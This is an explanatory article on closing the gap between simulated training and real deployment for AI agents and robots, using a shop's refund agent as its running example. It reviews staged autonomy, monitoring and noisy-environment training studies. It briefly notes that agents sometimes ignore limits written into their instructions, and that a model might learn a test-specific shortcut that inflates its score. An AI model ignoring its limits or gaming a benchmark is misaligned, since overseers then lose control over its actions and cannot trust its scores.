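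The setting was unusually favourable, though, because the agents in effect worked in an environment almost the same as their test environment. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, so the agents did not have to guess what a customer meant. Bun's tests are mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, so engineers can run the same tests on both versions. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes immediately, and engineers can discard a failed change before any user sees it.

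The refund agent has few of these advantages. Nobody has a complete description of what customers will ask, and a wrong payment leaves the shop's account at once. Checking last year's refunds against the shop's rules would be easier, because the agent could repeat each case and a person could review the result before anyone acted on it.

Organisations can also tidy the real environment. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) found that deploying agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers often depended on earlier work on data and documentation. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent roughly two years combining customer records and replacing separate systems before it launched an agent to help fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, already had a catalogue of its teams, systems and APIs for its assistant to draw on. Merging duplicate customer accounts removes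 one distortion for every agent an organisation deploys, and for its staff.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, and failed projects are less likely to appear in a press release. Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread use. A sim-to-real gap doesn't necessarily explain all of these cases, since a company may also drop a trial because it costs too much or nobody needs it.

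### How organisations limit exposure

Because tests miss some problems, organisations also try to reduce the harm those problems cause. The first method is to limit what the agent may do. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit reports, and people are responsible for the final analysis. For the refund agent, the payment service could refuse any refund above $100. This is safer than writing the limit into the agent's instructions, which agents sometimes ignore.

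Developers can limit an agent's authority without scripting every step. Nick Ung of Lyft argued in an interview with Lorica that a rigid script can stop an agent from handling situations its developers did not foresee. Lyft passes sensitive cases, such as fraud and safety complaints, to people and gives the agent some freedom in handling the rest.

The next step is a shadow trial, in which the agent reads real messages and proposes actions, but a person decides what to do. The shop can compare the agent's proposals with its staff's decisions on real requests and records without risking money. Customers never see the agent's own words, so the trial won't show how they would have reacted to them.

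A trial without mistakes shows less than many people expect. If an agent makes no wrong payments in n independent cases, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. It needs about 300 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 1%, and 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. The shop might therefore require more evidence for each increase in autonomy:

| What the agent may do | Clean cases needed first | Error rate ruled out |
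|---|---|---|
| Propose refunds for a person to pay | None | – |
| Pay refunds up to $50 | 300 | 1% |
| Pay refunds up to $500 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The cases also have to resemble the work at the next stage. Thousands of $20 refunds would not test how the agent handles a large refund that comes back as "pending", so the 3,000 cases should include large refunds that the agent proposed and a person paid.

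California applies a similar sequence to driverless cars. Companies first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for full deployment. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit for the first stage and six with a permit for the second. Cruise lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

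The mileage required for light vehicles is too low to establish safety by itself. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average about 0.19 such crashes in 50,000 miles, so it would have an 83% chance of finishing a stage without one. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The requirement can catch frequent problems, but regulators need other evidence about rare ones.

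Gradual release has the same limit. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month and gives the agent 1% of them in the first month, a serious fault can reach at most 100 customers. But a problem that affects one customer in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing among those 100. As the shop expands the service, it will meet problems that did not appear in the first month.

The shop therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after release. It can't rely on complaints alone, because a customer who receives too much money may never report it. Staff can check a random sample of conversations, review every large payment, and compare the agent's records with the bank's. Each new failure can then become a test for the next version. Lyft combines records of its agents' real behaviour with offline tests, and its engineers review changes to an agent's instructions before release.

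Monitoring is useful only if someone can reduce the agent's authority when the results get worse. After two wrong payments in a week, the shop might return to human approval for refunds above $50 but keep the agent running. Waymo's suspension was also partial. Its driverless cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, while on freeways the company went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

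## Training in varied and noisy environments

Spending limits and monitoring reduce the harm an agent does when it meets a problem that its tests missed. Developers can also try to prepare the agent for such problems by training it in many randomly varied versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomization. The refund agent's payment tool, for example, might fail often in one version and never in another.

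### The objective, and why an agent learns to retry

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the settings of one version of the simulator, such as how often the payment tool times out. Let p(ξ) be the probability that the training program picks those settings. If J_ξ(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect in that version, domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average:

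maximize over π: Σ p(ξ) J_ξ(π)

Ordinary training is the special case in which one version has probability 1. The developer chooses p(ξ), usually without knowing the real conditions, and hopes that they fall somewhere in the range. (Training for the worst version instead of the average one is a separate method, which the next section covers.)

Suppose a refund needs one successful call to the payment tool, and an agent can either give up after an error or retry once. If the tool never fails in training, both policies earn the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to retry. If calls fail independently 20% of the time, an agent that gives up succeeds in 80% of cases, while one that retries succeeds in 1 − 0.2² = 96%, because it fails only when both calls fail. On a task with three such calls, the rates are 51% and 88%.

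The developer doesn't need to know the real failure rate. If the tool never fails in half of the versions and fails 20% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is 90% without retrying and 98% with one retry, so retrying is still better.

Several of the studies below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average μ:

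advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the payment tool never fails and all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. But suppose four of the eight attempts hit a timeout, and the model retries successfully in one and stops trying in the other three. Five attempts get a reward of 1 and three get 0, so each success has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure one of about −1.29, which makes retrying more likely.

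This works only if the model sometimes retries by chance. In *Bench2Robust*, an Amazon study, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that their starting model recovered from failures too rarely to learn from its own attempts. So during training they added notes to the model's text that listed substitute tools and gave rules for when to retry or stop.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a simulator. The 96% figure depends on the assumption that a call that returns an error has changed nothing. This is always true of open errors in *Bench2Robust*, so retrying after one is always safe. In a real shop, a retry after a timeout can pay the customer twice. To teach an agent to check whether the first payment went through before retrying, the developer has to include timeouts where it did, and count a double payment as a failure.

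### From robots to language models

Researchers have added noise to simulators since at least 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues experimented with a small wheeled robot. The modern version dates from 2017, when Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures and then used it on real camera images. They reasoned that, with enough variation in training, the real world might look like another variation. Other researchers randomized physical properties such as mass and friction.

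A fixed range of simulated conditions may be too narrow to include real ones, or too wide for a policy to learn from at first. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using a program that widened the range, and so made training harder, only as the policy improved. Another 2019 project used trials on a real robot to adjust the range.

These robotics projects tested their policies on real images or machines. The language-model agents below were tested on other benchmarks, so those studies don't measure the effect on real use.

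### Training on misleading tools

In the AgentRobustBench tests, misleading tool names and failing tools did far more damage than typos. Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce this weakness through training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with an existing recipe that rewards the model for choosing the right tool and inputs on about 4,000 requests, but they perturbed every request, using 16 kinds of typos, rewordings, look-alike tools and misleading names or descriptions. They left out runtime errors such as timeouts to see whether training on the other problems would help with those too.

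The table gives the accuracy of the starting model, a model trained on the original clean requests, and a model trained on the perturbed ones.

| Test | Starting model | Clean training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typos and rewording | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Look-alike tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
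| Runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Perturbed training included no runtime errors, yet it raised accuracy after them by about nine points compared with clean training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. The model made no second call in about 240 cases, down from 380, and a wrong second call in about 460, up from 428.

But clean training had made the model worse at handling errors than it was at the start, so about half of the nine points comes from avoiding that damage. Runtime errors lowered accuracy from its clean level by 23.7 points in the starting model and by 23.1 points in the model with perturbed training. Perturbed training therefore mostly kept the model from getting worse at handling errors, and did little to reduce its original weakness.

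A separate experiment tested transfer more directly by training only on typos, rewordings and look-alike tools. This raised accuracy on misleading names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading names and descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Over a third of that improvement was therefore possible without training on misleading names and descriptions, but the rest required it.

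Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The agent has a tool called "country_info.capital", but the grader accepts only an added tool called "cou_info.cap", which the model could identify as correct only from its description. A model that practises on many such cases may learn to read descriptions, or it may learn that the abbreviated name is usually correct, which would raise its score on this test but be useless outside it.

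The test also covers only brief errors. When a timeout recurred up to three times, the recovery rate of the model with clean training fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure for the model with perturbed training, so its greater persistence might not last through a longer outage.

### Mixing clean and noisy conversations

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as agents on whole conversations instead of single requests. A language model introduced noise by making simulated customers vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and by making tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or extra data. Their noisy test was *AgentNoiseBench*, whose team overlaps with theirs.

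Each model attempted every task many times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. The program computed advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Otherwise, a mediocre clean attempt could look better than an excellent noisy one because the task is easier without noise.

Training began without noise. For each kind of noise, the program tracked the gap

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts

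and made the noise more frequent and more severe when Δ fell below a threshold, which they set at 0.05. If the refund agent succeeded in 70% of clean attempts and 67% of noisy ones, for example, its next attempts would be harder.

The table averages the published success rates over six areas of work, including shops, airlines and food delivery. The last column gives the robustness ratio R, calculated from these averages.

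| Model and training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean and noisy training | 29.9% | 25.9% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean and noisy training | 37.7% | 32.1% | 0.85 |

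Training without noise improved both scores but barely changed R. Adding noise to the training raised R by about 0.09 for both models and slightly improved their scores on the clean tests.

In one shop task the researchers describe, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse, and some tool calls fail. The original Qwen3-8B found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained version returned both items. In 78% of the 23 shop tasks that only the trained version solved under noise, the original also gathered the right information but failed to take the final action.

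These gains show that practice helps with familiar kinds of noise, because the noise categories in training were nearly the same as those in the test. The tasks may have been familiar too, since the paper's appendix lists τ²-bench and VitaBench, the sources of the test tasks, as sources of training tasks. The comparison with clean training is still fair because the models trained that way used the same tasks, but the results don't show how the agents would handle a new shop or a new kind of fault.

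Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| No gradual increase in difficulty | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| No noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| No further training | 13.8% | 11.8% |

Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered most. The model learned very little when every attempt was noisy. The evidence for raising the difficulty gradually is much weaker, because the 1.5-point gain on the noisy test is only six more successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance.

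Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding noise to instructions and tool responses while training the company's own model, starting with mild noise and increasing it as the model adapts.

### Adding irrelevant text

A developer may not know which tasks an agent will face, let alone which faults. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment and tested it in others. Their study, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, was led by researchers at Meta and used a web shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory.

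Training in one environment usually made the model worse in the others. To limit this, the researchers added irrelevant text to the model's observations in half of the training runs. An agent told to slice an apple might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The correct actions stayed the same, so the agent had to learn to pick out the relevant facts.

The table gives average success in the three environments the model did not train in. These runs started from a model that had already learned from examples of the household, web-shop and laboratory tasks.

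| Training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Web shop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Irrelevant text reduced the loss in all three cases, but the average never rose above its starting point. Another set of runs from a model without those examples had the same pattern. The method therefore helps an agent keep abilities it already has, but there is little sign that it adds new ones.

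Unlike the other two studies, this one tests agents on unfamiliar tasks, but it measures generalization, not robustness. For example, an agent that learned to ignore a blue wall may still rely on a false delivery date.

Written reasoning sometimes made a larger difference. After training in the household environment, the model solved 30.5% of web-shop tasks if it reasoned in writing before acting, and 1.0% if it had trained and acted without written reasoning. Models that trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, kept more of their other abilities than models that trained in the more realistic household environment. Liu and colleagues suggest that long, detailed observations and tasks that require planning are more useful than a realistic setting, but note that four environments are too few to establish this.

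### When too much variation disrupts training

Several of these results support the objection that noise can stop an agent from learning at all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small model whose tools randomly returned a message saying they were unavailable. Lower error rates made little difference, but at 10% the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and it scored lower on tests.

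A 10% error rate can be severe on a long task. If a task takes 20 calls, about 88% of attempts contain at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). When nearly every attempt fails, the rewards in a group are all zero, so the advantages are too. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues could perturb every training request without harm, while noise in every attempt ruined training on food-delivery conversations. A single request with a misleading tool name requires one correct decision, but noise can disrupt a conversation at many points.

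Developers can keep some attempts clean and limit the number of faults per task. They can also restrict how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that without this restriction, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds as the model began repeating itself. With it, they could train at a fault rate of 40% per call, up to five random faults per task. The objection is therefore a good reason to introduce noise carefully, but not to avoid it.

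### When the range misses reality

A harder problem is that p(ξ) covers only the variations the developer thought of. Training on typos and timeouts, however many, would not teach the refund agent to make a second call when a refund is "pending".

One reply is that varied training teaches general habits, such as retrying or looking for another source, that remain useful when the details change. *Bench2Robust* gives this some support. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on shop tasks in which the original tool could still work after a retry, the agent had to switch to a substitute, or no route to the goal remained. On 402 new shop tasks with faulty tools, success rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. Most of the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of work. Success rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and by 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200, on a general test of tool use.

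Even within the simulated shop, giving the untrained model notes at run time helped more than training did. The notes listed substitute tools, rules for recovery and how often past recoveries had succeeded, and they raised the success rate to 36.9%. With both training and notes, the rate was 40.8%. However, the program updated the notes after each task based on whether the agent had succeeded, which a real shop may not know for weeks.

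The agent may also have learned little about when to stop. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included impossible tasks but gave no reward for recognising them, because they worried that the agent would start giving up on solvable ones. A developer could instead reward stopping only when the simulator has blocked every way to complete the task, since the developer can always check this in the simulator.

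Choosing the range from evidence answers the objection better. The shop can record which errors its real tools return and how long they last, and add new ones as they appear. This brings domain randomization closer to simulator calibration, which tries to match the real environment rather than cover many variations of it.

### The cost in clean conditions

Training an agent to handle faults can also make it too cautious, depending partly on whether it can tell that something is wrong. The refund agent can detect a timeout, so it can retry after an error and behave normally otherwise, without affecting other customers. It can catch a false amount only by checking every amount, because a false one looks like a correct one.

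Suppose checking catches every false amount but takes so long that 3% of customers leave. An agent that checks then succeeds in 97% of cases, whether or not the tool makes errors. An agent that trusts the tool succeeds in 100% of cases if the tool is always right, and in 95% if it is wrong 5% of the time. Training only with the faulty tool therefore favours checking, which lowers the success rate by three points when the tool is always right. Training equally with both tools favours trusting, which succeeds in 97.5% of cases on average. The best policy depends on p(ξ), so exaggerating how common a fault is can make an agent worse at ordinary work.

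The studies found little such loss in success rates. In *Bench2Robust*, clean success was 64.3% before training and 64.5% after. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding irrelevant text raised or lowered success in the training environment by at most four points.

But success rates don't measure how much an agent writes. On clean shop tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent trained with noise wrote about 3,900 tokens per conversation, while the agent trained without it wrote about 2,000. The shop would pay for the extra text, and its customers might have to read it.

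### The indoor training effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained without noise sometimes did better in noisy tests than agents trained with the same noise. This challenges the assumption that an agent should train in conditions like those it will meet. The title comes from a comparison with tennis, where a beginner might learn the strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

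The researchers, from MIT and Harvard, built 60 variants of three simple video games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, on small grids. They added noise to the transition probabilities, so that a ghost in Pac-Man might suddenly jump to a distant square. They compared agents trained in the noisy game with agents trained in the ordinary game, testing both in the noisy game. Most of the agents learned by keeping a table of how good each action was in each situation. Each agent played 1,000 training games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents.

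The agent trained in the ordinary game scored higher in many of the variants. According to MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025), this happened both when ghosts made impossible jumps and when they moved normally but went up and down more often than sideways.

No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the effect must come from the learning process. Noise makes the result of each action erratic, so an agent needs more games to work out which actions are good. With enough games and a suitable learning method, the agent in the noisy game should in principle catch up.

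Bono and colleagues found that the effect also depends on which combinations of situation and action each agent had tried. The agent trained in the ordinary game tended to match or beat the one trained in the noisy game when both had tried mostly the same combinations, but the agent from the noisy game tended to do better when they had tried different ones. Bono gave MIT another tennis example to explain this, in which someone who practises only forehands indoors will struggle if outdoor play also requires backhands.

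This condition largely removes the conflict with the studies of language models. A refund agent whose tools never fail in training gets no practice in responding to timeouts or other errors, just as the player in Bono's example gets no practice with the backhand. In Pac-Man, by contrast, an agent can already encounter most of the positions that matter in the ordinary game.

The food-delivery results show a similar pattern. On the noisy test, the model trained with noise in every attempt did slightly worse than the model trained with none. That difference was under three points and could be chance, but on the clean test the gap was over six points. The best results came from a mixture, in which the model could learn the task in clean attempts and practise recovery in noisy ones.

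The comparison is limited because a Pac-Man agent starts with an empty table, while a language model starts with extensive knowledge. Bono and colleagues repeated some Pac-Man experiments with a neural network and got consistent results, but they describe real environments and more complex learning methods as open questions.

The condition suggests training the refund agent with pending payments and lost confirmations, because they create situations that clean training never contains. Typos may add less, because the language model was already trained on millions of them, and filling every training conversation with more could slow learning.

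## Making simulators more accurate, and training for the worst case

Developers who train an agent under varied conditions have to guess how widely real conditions vary. They can replace part of that guess with real data, using it to correct the simulator, change what the agent observes, or train the agent further outside the simulator. If they can't find out how often bad conditions will occur, they can train for the worst conditions they consider plausible instead of the average ones.

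### Estimating physical parameters

The most direct way to make a simulator more accurate is to adjust its settings until the simulated robot moves like the real one, which roboticists call system identification. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, applied it to several legged robots, including the four-legged ANYmal, which weighs about 53 kg. They suspended the robot so that its legs could move freely, commanded every joint to swing back and forth at increasing speed, and recorded the joint positions. About 20 seconds of data was enough to adjust the simulator.

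They then sent the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies with different settings, and scored each copy over the k recorded moments:

error = (1/k) Σ (real joint positions − simulated joint positions)²

A search program adjusted 49 settings: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each of the 12 joints, plus one delay for the whole robot. It kept the combinations with the smallest errors, varied them and tried again, for 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

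A policy trained in the uncorrected simulator lost control of the real ANYmal within about three seconds when walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. When commanded to walk at 1 metre per second, the robot reached about 0.85 with a policy trained in the fitted simulator. During training, Bjelonic and colleagues varied the terrain, the ground friction and the pushes the robot received, but not the physics of its joints. They also report a 32% fall in the energy needed to travel a given distance, but that figure compares two generations of ANYmal at different air temperatures.

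The fitted simulator was still incomplete, because none of the 49 numbers described the battery. ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 in reality, where the battery could not supply enough current.

Fitting a simulator more closely to a real robot does not always improve the robot's behaviour. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), better parameter estimates improved predictions of a real robot's motion but did little to improve its control. *RoboColiseum* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task. This is good evidence that the simulator can predict which combinations will do well, but it doesn't show that the gap is small, because the correlation would be 1 even if every real score were half the simulated one.

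### Grounded action transformation

Some errors are hard to remove by adjusting a simulator's settings. In *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, Hanna and Stone (2017) changed the commands sent to the simulator and left its physics alone. In one of their simulators of NAO, a small humanoid robot, a joint reached the commanded angle almost instantly, while the real joint lagged behind.

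Suppose the policy tells a joint to move 10 degrees and the real joint manages only 7 in the time available. If a program changes the command to 7 before it reaches the simulator, the simulated joint ends up where the real one would. The policy asked for 10 and got 7, so it learns to walk with sluggish joints. The full method has six steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and in the simulator, and record each state, action and result.
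2. Use the robot's records to train a forward model, f, which predicts the robot's next joint positions from its state and action.
3. Use the simulator's records to train an inverse model, f_sim⁻¹, which finds the action that would produce a given result in the simulator.
4. Whenever the policy chooses action a in state s, send the simulator this action instead: g(s, a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s, a)).
5. Improve the policy by trial and error in this "grounded" simulator.
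6. Test the best candidates on the real robot, keep the winner, and start again with new data if needed.

Errors in the two models can make the simulated robot unsteady, so Hanna and Stone sent the simulator a blend of the new and original actions, αg(s, a) + (1 − α)a. They set α as high as they could while keeping the walk stable.

One round took 30,000 simulated runs but only 65 real ones, and raised the robot's speed from 19.5 to 26.3 centimetres per second. A second round raised it to 28.0, which was 43% faster than the original walk. Part of that gain did not require learning, because Hanna and Stone had run the original walk at 75% of its maximum setting. The final learned walk was 15% faster than the original at its full setting, which reached 24.3 centimetres per second.

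They also compared the method with adding random noise to the robot's actions, running ten trials of each in a second, more realistic simulator that stood in for the real world.

| Simulator used for training | Average improvement in speed | Trials without a stable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.1% | 7 |
| With random noise | 18.9% | 5 |
| Grounded | 22.5% | 1 |

With so few trials, the advantage over noise could be luck, but the difference between seven failures and one probably isn't.

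The method assumes that some simulated action can reproduce each real result, which may not hold when the robot pushes against an object. The correction is reliable only for movements similar to those in the data, so it gets worse as the policy changes. The model f also predicts only one result for each action. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) extends the method to random results. A refund agent would need that extension because payment calls usually succeed, so a model that predicted only the most likely response would never produce a timeout.

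Liu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a version for software agents in which a learned function turns simulated tool results into realistic ones. If the shop's records show that refunds over $100 come back as "pending", the function would replace the simulator's "paid" with "pending". This corrects the result instead of the action, which is closer to what Aljalbout and colleagues call residual simulation, where a learned model adjusts the simulator's predictions.

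### Aligning simulated and real observations

Domain adaptation makes the simulated and real observations that a policy receives more alike. In one version that Da and colleagues describe, a neural network condenses each camera image into a set of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to classify the image as real or simulated. Training rewards the first network for making the second misclassify images. A system called VR-Goggles instead translates real images into the simulator's style while the robot is running.

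Alignment can remove differences that matter. If only the real images include wet floors, a network that learns to hide the difference between real and simulated images may discard the shine that shows a floor is slippery.

Software agents can use the VR-Goggles approach without any training, as Luo and colleagues showed by translating Chinese requests into English before the agent read them.

### Fine-tuning on real trials

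A developer can also keep the simulator as it is and continue training the policy in the real world. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 such training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. After training in simulation, the arm could find a cube but often failed to lift it. With about ten minutes of real-world practice, it succeeded almost every time.

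The same practice can make a policy worse if done carelessly. The policy learns alongside a critic, a network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, so some are too high for the real robot. The policy shifts towards these overrated actions and gets into unfamiliar situations, where the critic is even less accurate. As and colleagues prevented this by updating the critic 20 times for each policy update and making the policy updates smaller. Without these changes, training failed to improve any of the three robots. People still had to reset the robots between attempts.

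Training in simulation first helps a robot learn more from the same real data. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm trained on 128 real demonstrations of moving a chess king. It succeeded in 18 of 25 trials if it had first trained in simulation, and in 2 of 25 if it had not. With 32 demonstrations, it succeeded in 7 trials with the simulation training and in none without it.

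A policy trained on real data from one place may learn only about that place. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) fine-tuned a general robot policy on 200 demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen. The policy completed 67.8% of task steps there, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. Another policy, trained entirely in varied simulated kitchens with a calibrated robot, averaged 54.4% and performed consistently across the three places. The tasks differed between places, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the choice of tasks alone doesn't easily explain a fall from 68% to under 30%.

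Letting the refund agent learn by trial and error on real customers would be risky, because a wrong refund can't be reset like a simulator. A shadow trial is safer, and employees' corrections to the agent's proposals can become demonstrations for further training.

### Copied systems and recorded calls

Besides running its own order system on a copy of the database, the shop may need stand-ins for websites it doesn't control, such as the working replicas that researchers build. WebArena, a 2023 benchmark, includes an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site that run on the tester's own computers. A replica stays the same from one test to the next, which makes results comparable, but it won't reflect later redesigns of the original.

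Developers can use production logs, which record real tool calls, to choose the simulator's settings. Suppose the shop's last 10,000 payment calls include 200 timeouts, and the bank's records show that 150 of those payments went through. The simulated tool should time out on 2% of calls, and the payment should still go through in three quarters of those timeouts. Rare faults may still be missing from the logs.

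A developer can also replay a recorded case that an employee handled and let the agent handle it from the start. However, the log contains responses only to the calls the employee made. If the employee looked the customer up by email and the agent tries her surname, there is no recorded response. The customer's recorded messages may not fit either, because she was answering the employee's questions. Throwing out such cases would bias the test, since it would leave only those in which the agent behaved like the employee. Instead, the developer can get the missing response by running the new call on a copy of the database from that day. A user simulator can take over the conversation, though it introduces errors of its own.

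None of this proves that training in the corrected simulator will make an agent do better with real customers. To test that, the shop would have to train one agent in the corrected simulator and another in the original, then compare them on real requests.

### Tools simulated by a language model

When a developer has neither a copy of the system nor many logs, a language model can simulate the tools. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and o4-mini descriptions of the tools, the company's rules and a sample conversation, and had them write new conversations, including the tools' responses. This expanded about 5,000 airline and shop conversations to 90,000. The table shows how Qwen3-8B, a small model, did on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench after training on these conversations.

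| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% |
| The original 5,000 conversations | 35.7% |
| The 90,000 simulated conversations | 49.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with simulated tools | 51.0% |

Most of the gain came from imitating the written conversations. Reinforcement learning, in which o4-mini both simulated the tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded, added less than two points.

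The study measures success on a benchmark with mock tools, so it doesn't show whether the gap to real use got smaller. The original conversations also resembled the test tasks, and the simulated responses are made up. In one example, the agent requested a customer's record that the simulating model didn't have, so the model generated a fake email address, home address and credit card. Such responses can teach an agent how to call a tool and read the output, but they wouldn't reflect a particular shop's rule, such as holding refunds over $100, unless someone gave the model that rule. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how well language models simulate environments.

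A similar method in robotics has been tested on real machines. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action a robot takes. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a policy trained in a world model did better on a real robot than one trained in a conventional simulator on every task but one, even though the conventional simulator included digital copies of the test set-ups. In *XPACE* (2026), a world model generated practice at recovering from mistakes, and average success on three real tasks rose from 61.7% to 86.7%, with 20 trials per task before and after. These results don't carry over directly to simulated tools, because a world model can learn physical regularities from recordings, but a company's refund procedure is often arbitrary, and a model can't predict it from other companies' procedures.

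### Training for the worst case

Better data helps only with conditions that the developer can measure. Worst-case training chooses the policy with the best result in the least favourable environment of a specified set, U:

maximize over π: min J_ξ(π), where the minimum is over all ξ in U

As before, ξ stands for the settings of one environment and J_ξ(π) for the reward that policy π can expect there. Domain randomization maximizes the average instead. The two objectives can favour different policies:

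| | Calm conditions | Disturbed conditions | Average if 80% of cases are calm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Policy B | 70% | 65% | 69% | 65% |

If p is the share of calm cases, A has the better average when

90p + 40(1 − p) > 70p + 65(1 − p),

which simplifies to 45p > 25. A is therefore better on average only if conditions are calm more than about 56% of the time.

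A shop that has measured 80% calm cases over a year has good reason to choose A, but one opening in a new country may know only a likely range. Distributionally robust learning, which Da and colleagues describe as training for unknown but bounded changes, can use such a range. If between 60% and 90% of cases will be calm, the least favourable mix is 60%, where A succeeds in 70% of cases and B in 68%. If the share could be as low as 50%, B is the better choice, with 67.5% success against 65% for A. The choice can therefore depend on a rough estimate of the lower limit.

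Success rates also leave out the cost of failure. Suppose a failure costs the shop $10 in calm conditions and $50 in disturbed ones, because the agent may pay twice. If 80% of cases are calm, A's failures cost an average of $6.80 per case and B's cost $5.90. B is now better on average too, so a developer who puts realistic costs into the reward may not need a worst-case objective.

The best solution is an agent that can tell which conditions it is in. If it acts like A when tools work normally and like B after the first sign of trouble, it succeeds in up to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85% of cases, and its worst case is still 65%.

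A training program can repeatedly find the conditions in which the current policy does worst and give them more weight. Da and colleagues also describe methods that replace some of the agent's chosen actions with harmful ones during training. Much of the research on distributionally robust learning that they review consists of mathematical guarantees, some of which assume that simple linear formulas can describe the problem, which is far from the case for a language model with a set of tools. For software agents, Liu and colleagues recommend training for clean performance and robustness together, but this is also a proposal that they did not test in an experiment.

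### Caution, privacy and outdated simulators

Worst-case training can make an agent too cautious, because it gives no credit for doing better in any environment except the worst. Policy B gives up 20 points in calm conditions for this reason. An environment where no policy can succeed causes a more serious problem. If U includes a permanent outage and only completed refunds count, every policy's worst-case score is zero, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

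One remedy is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best possible result in each environment. If the best possible results are 90% in calm conditions and 65% in disturbed ones, A's largest shortfall is 25 points and B's is 20. Neither policy falls short in the outage, so the outage no longer affects the choice. As with domain randomization, the developer still has to decide which conditions to include.

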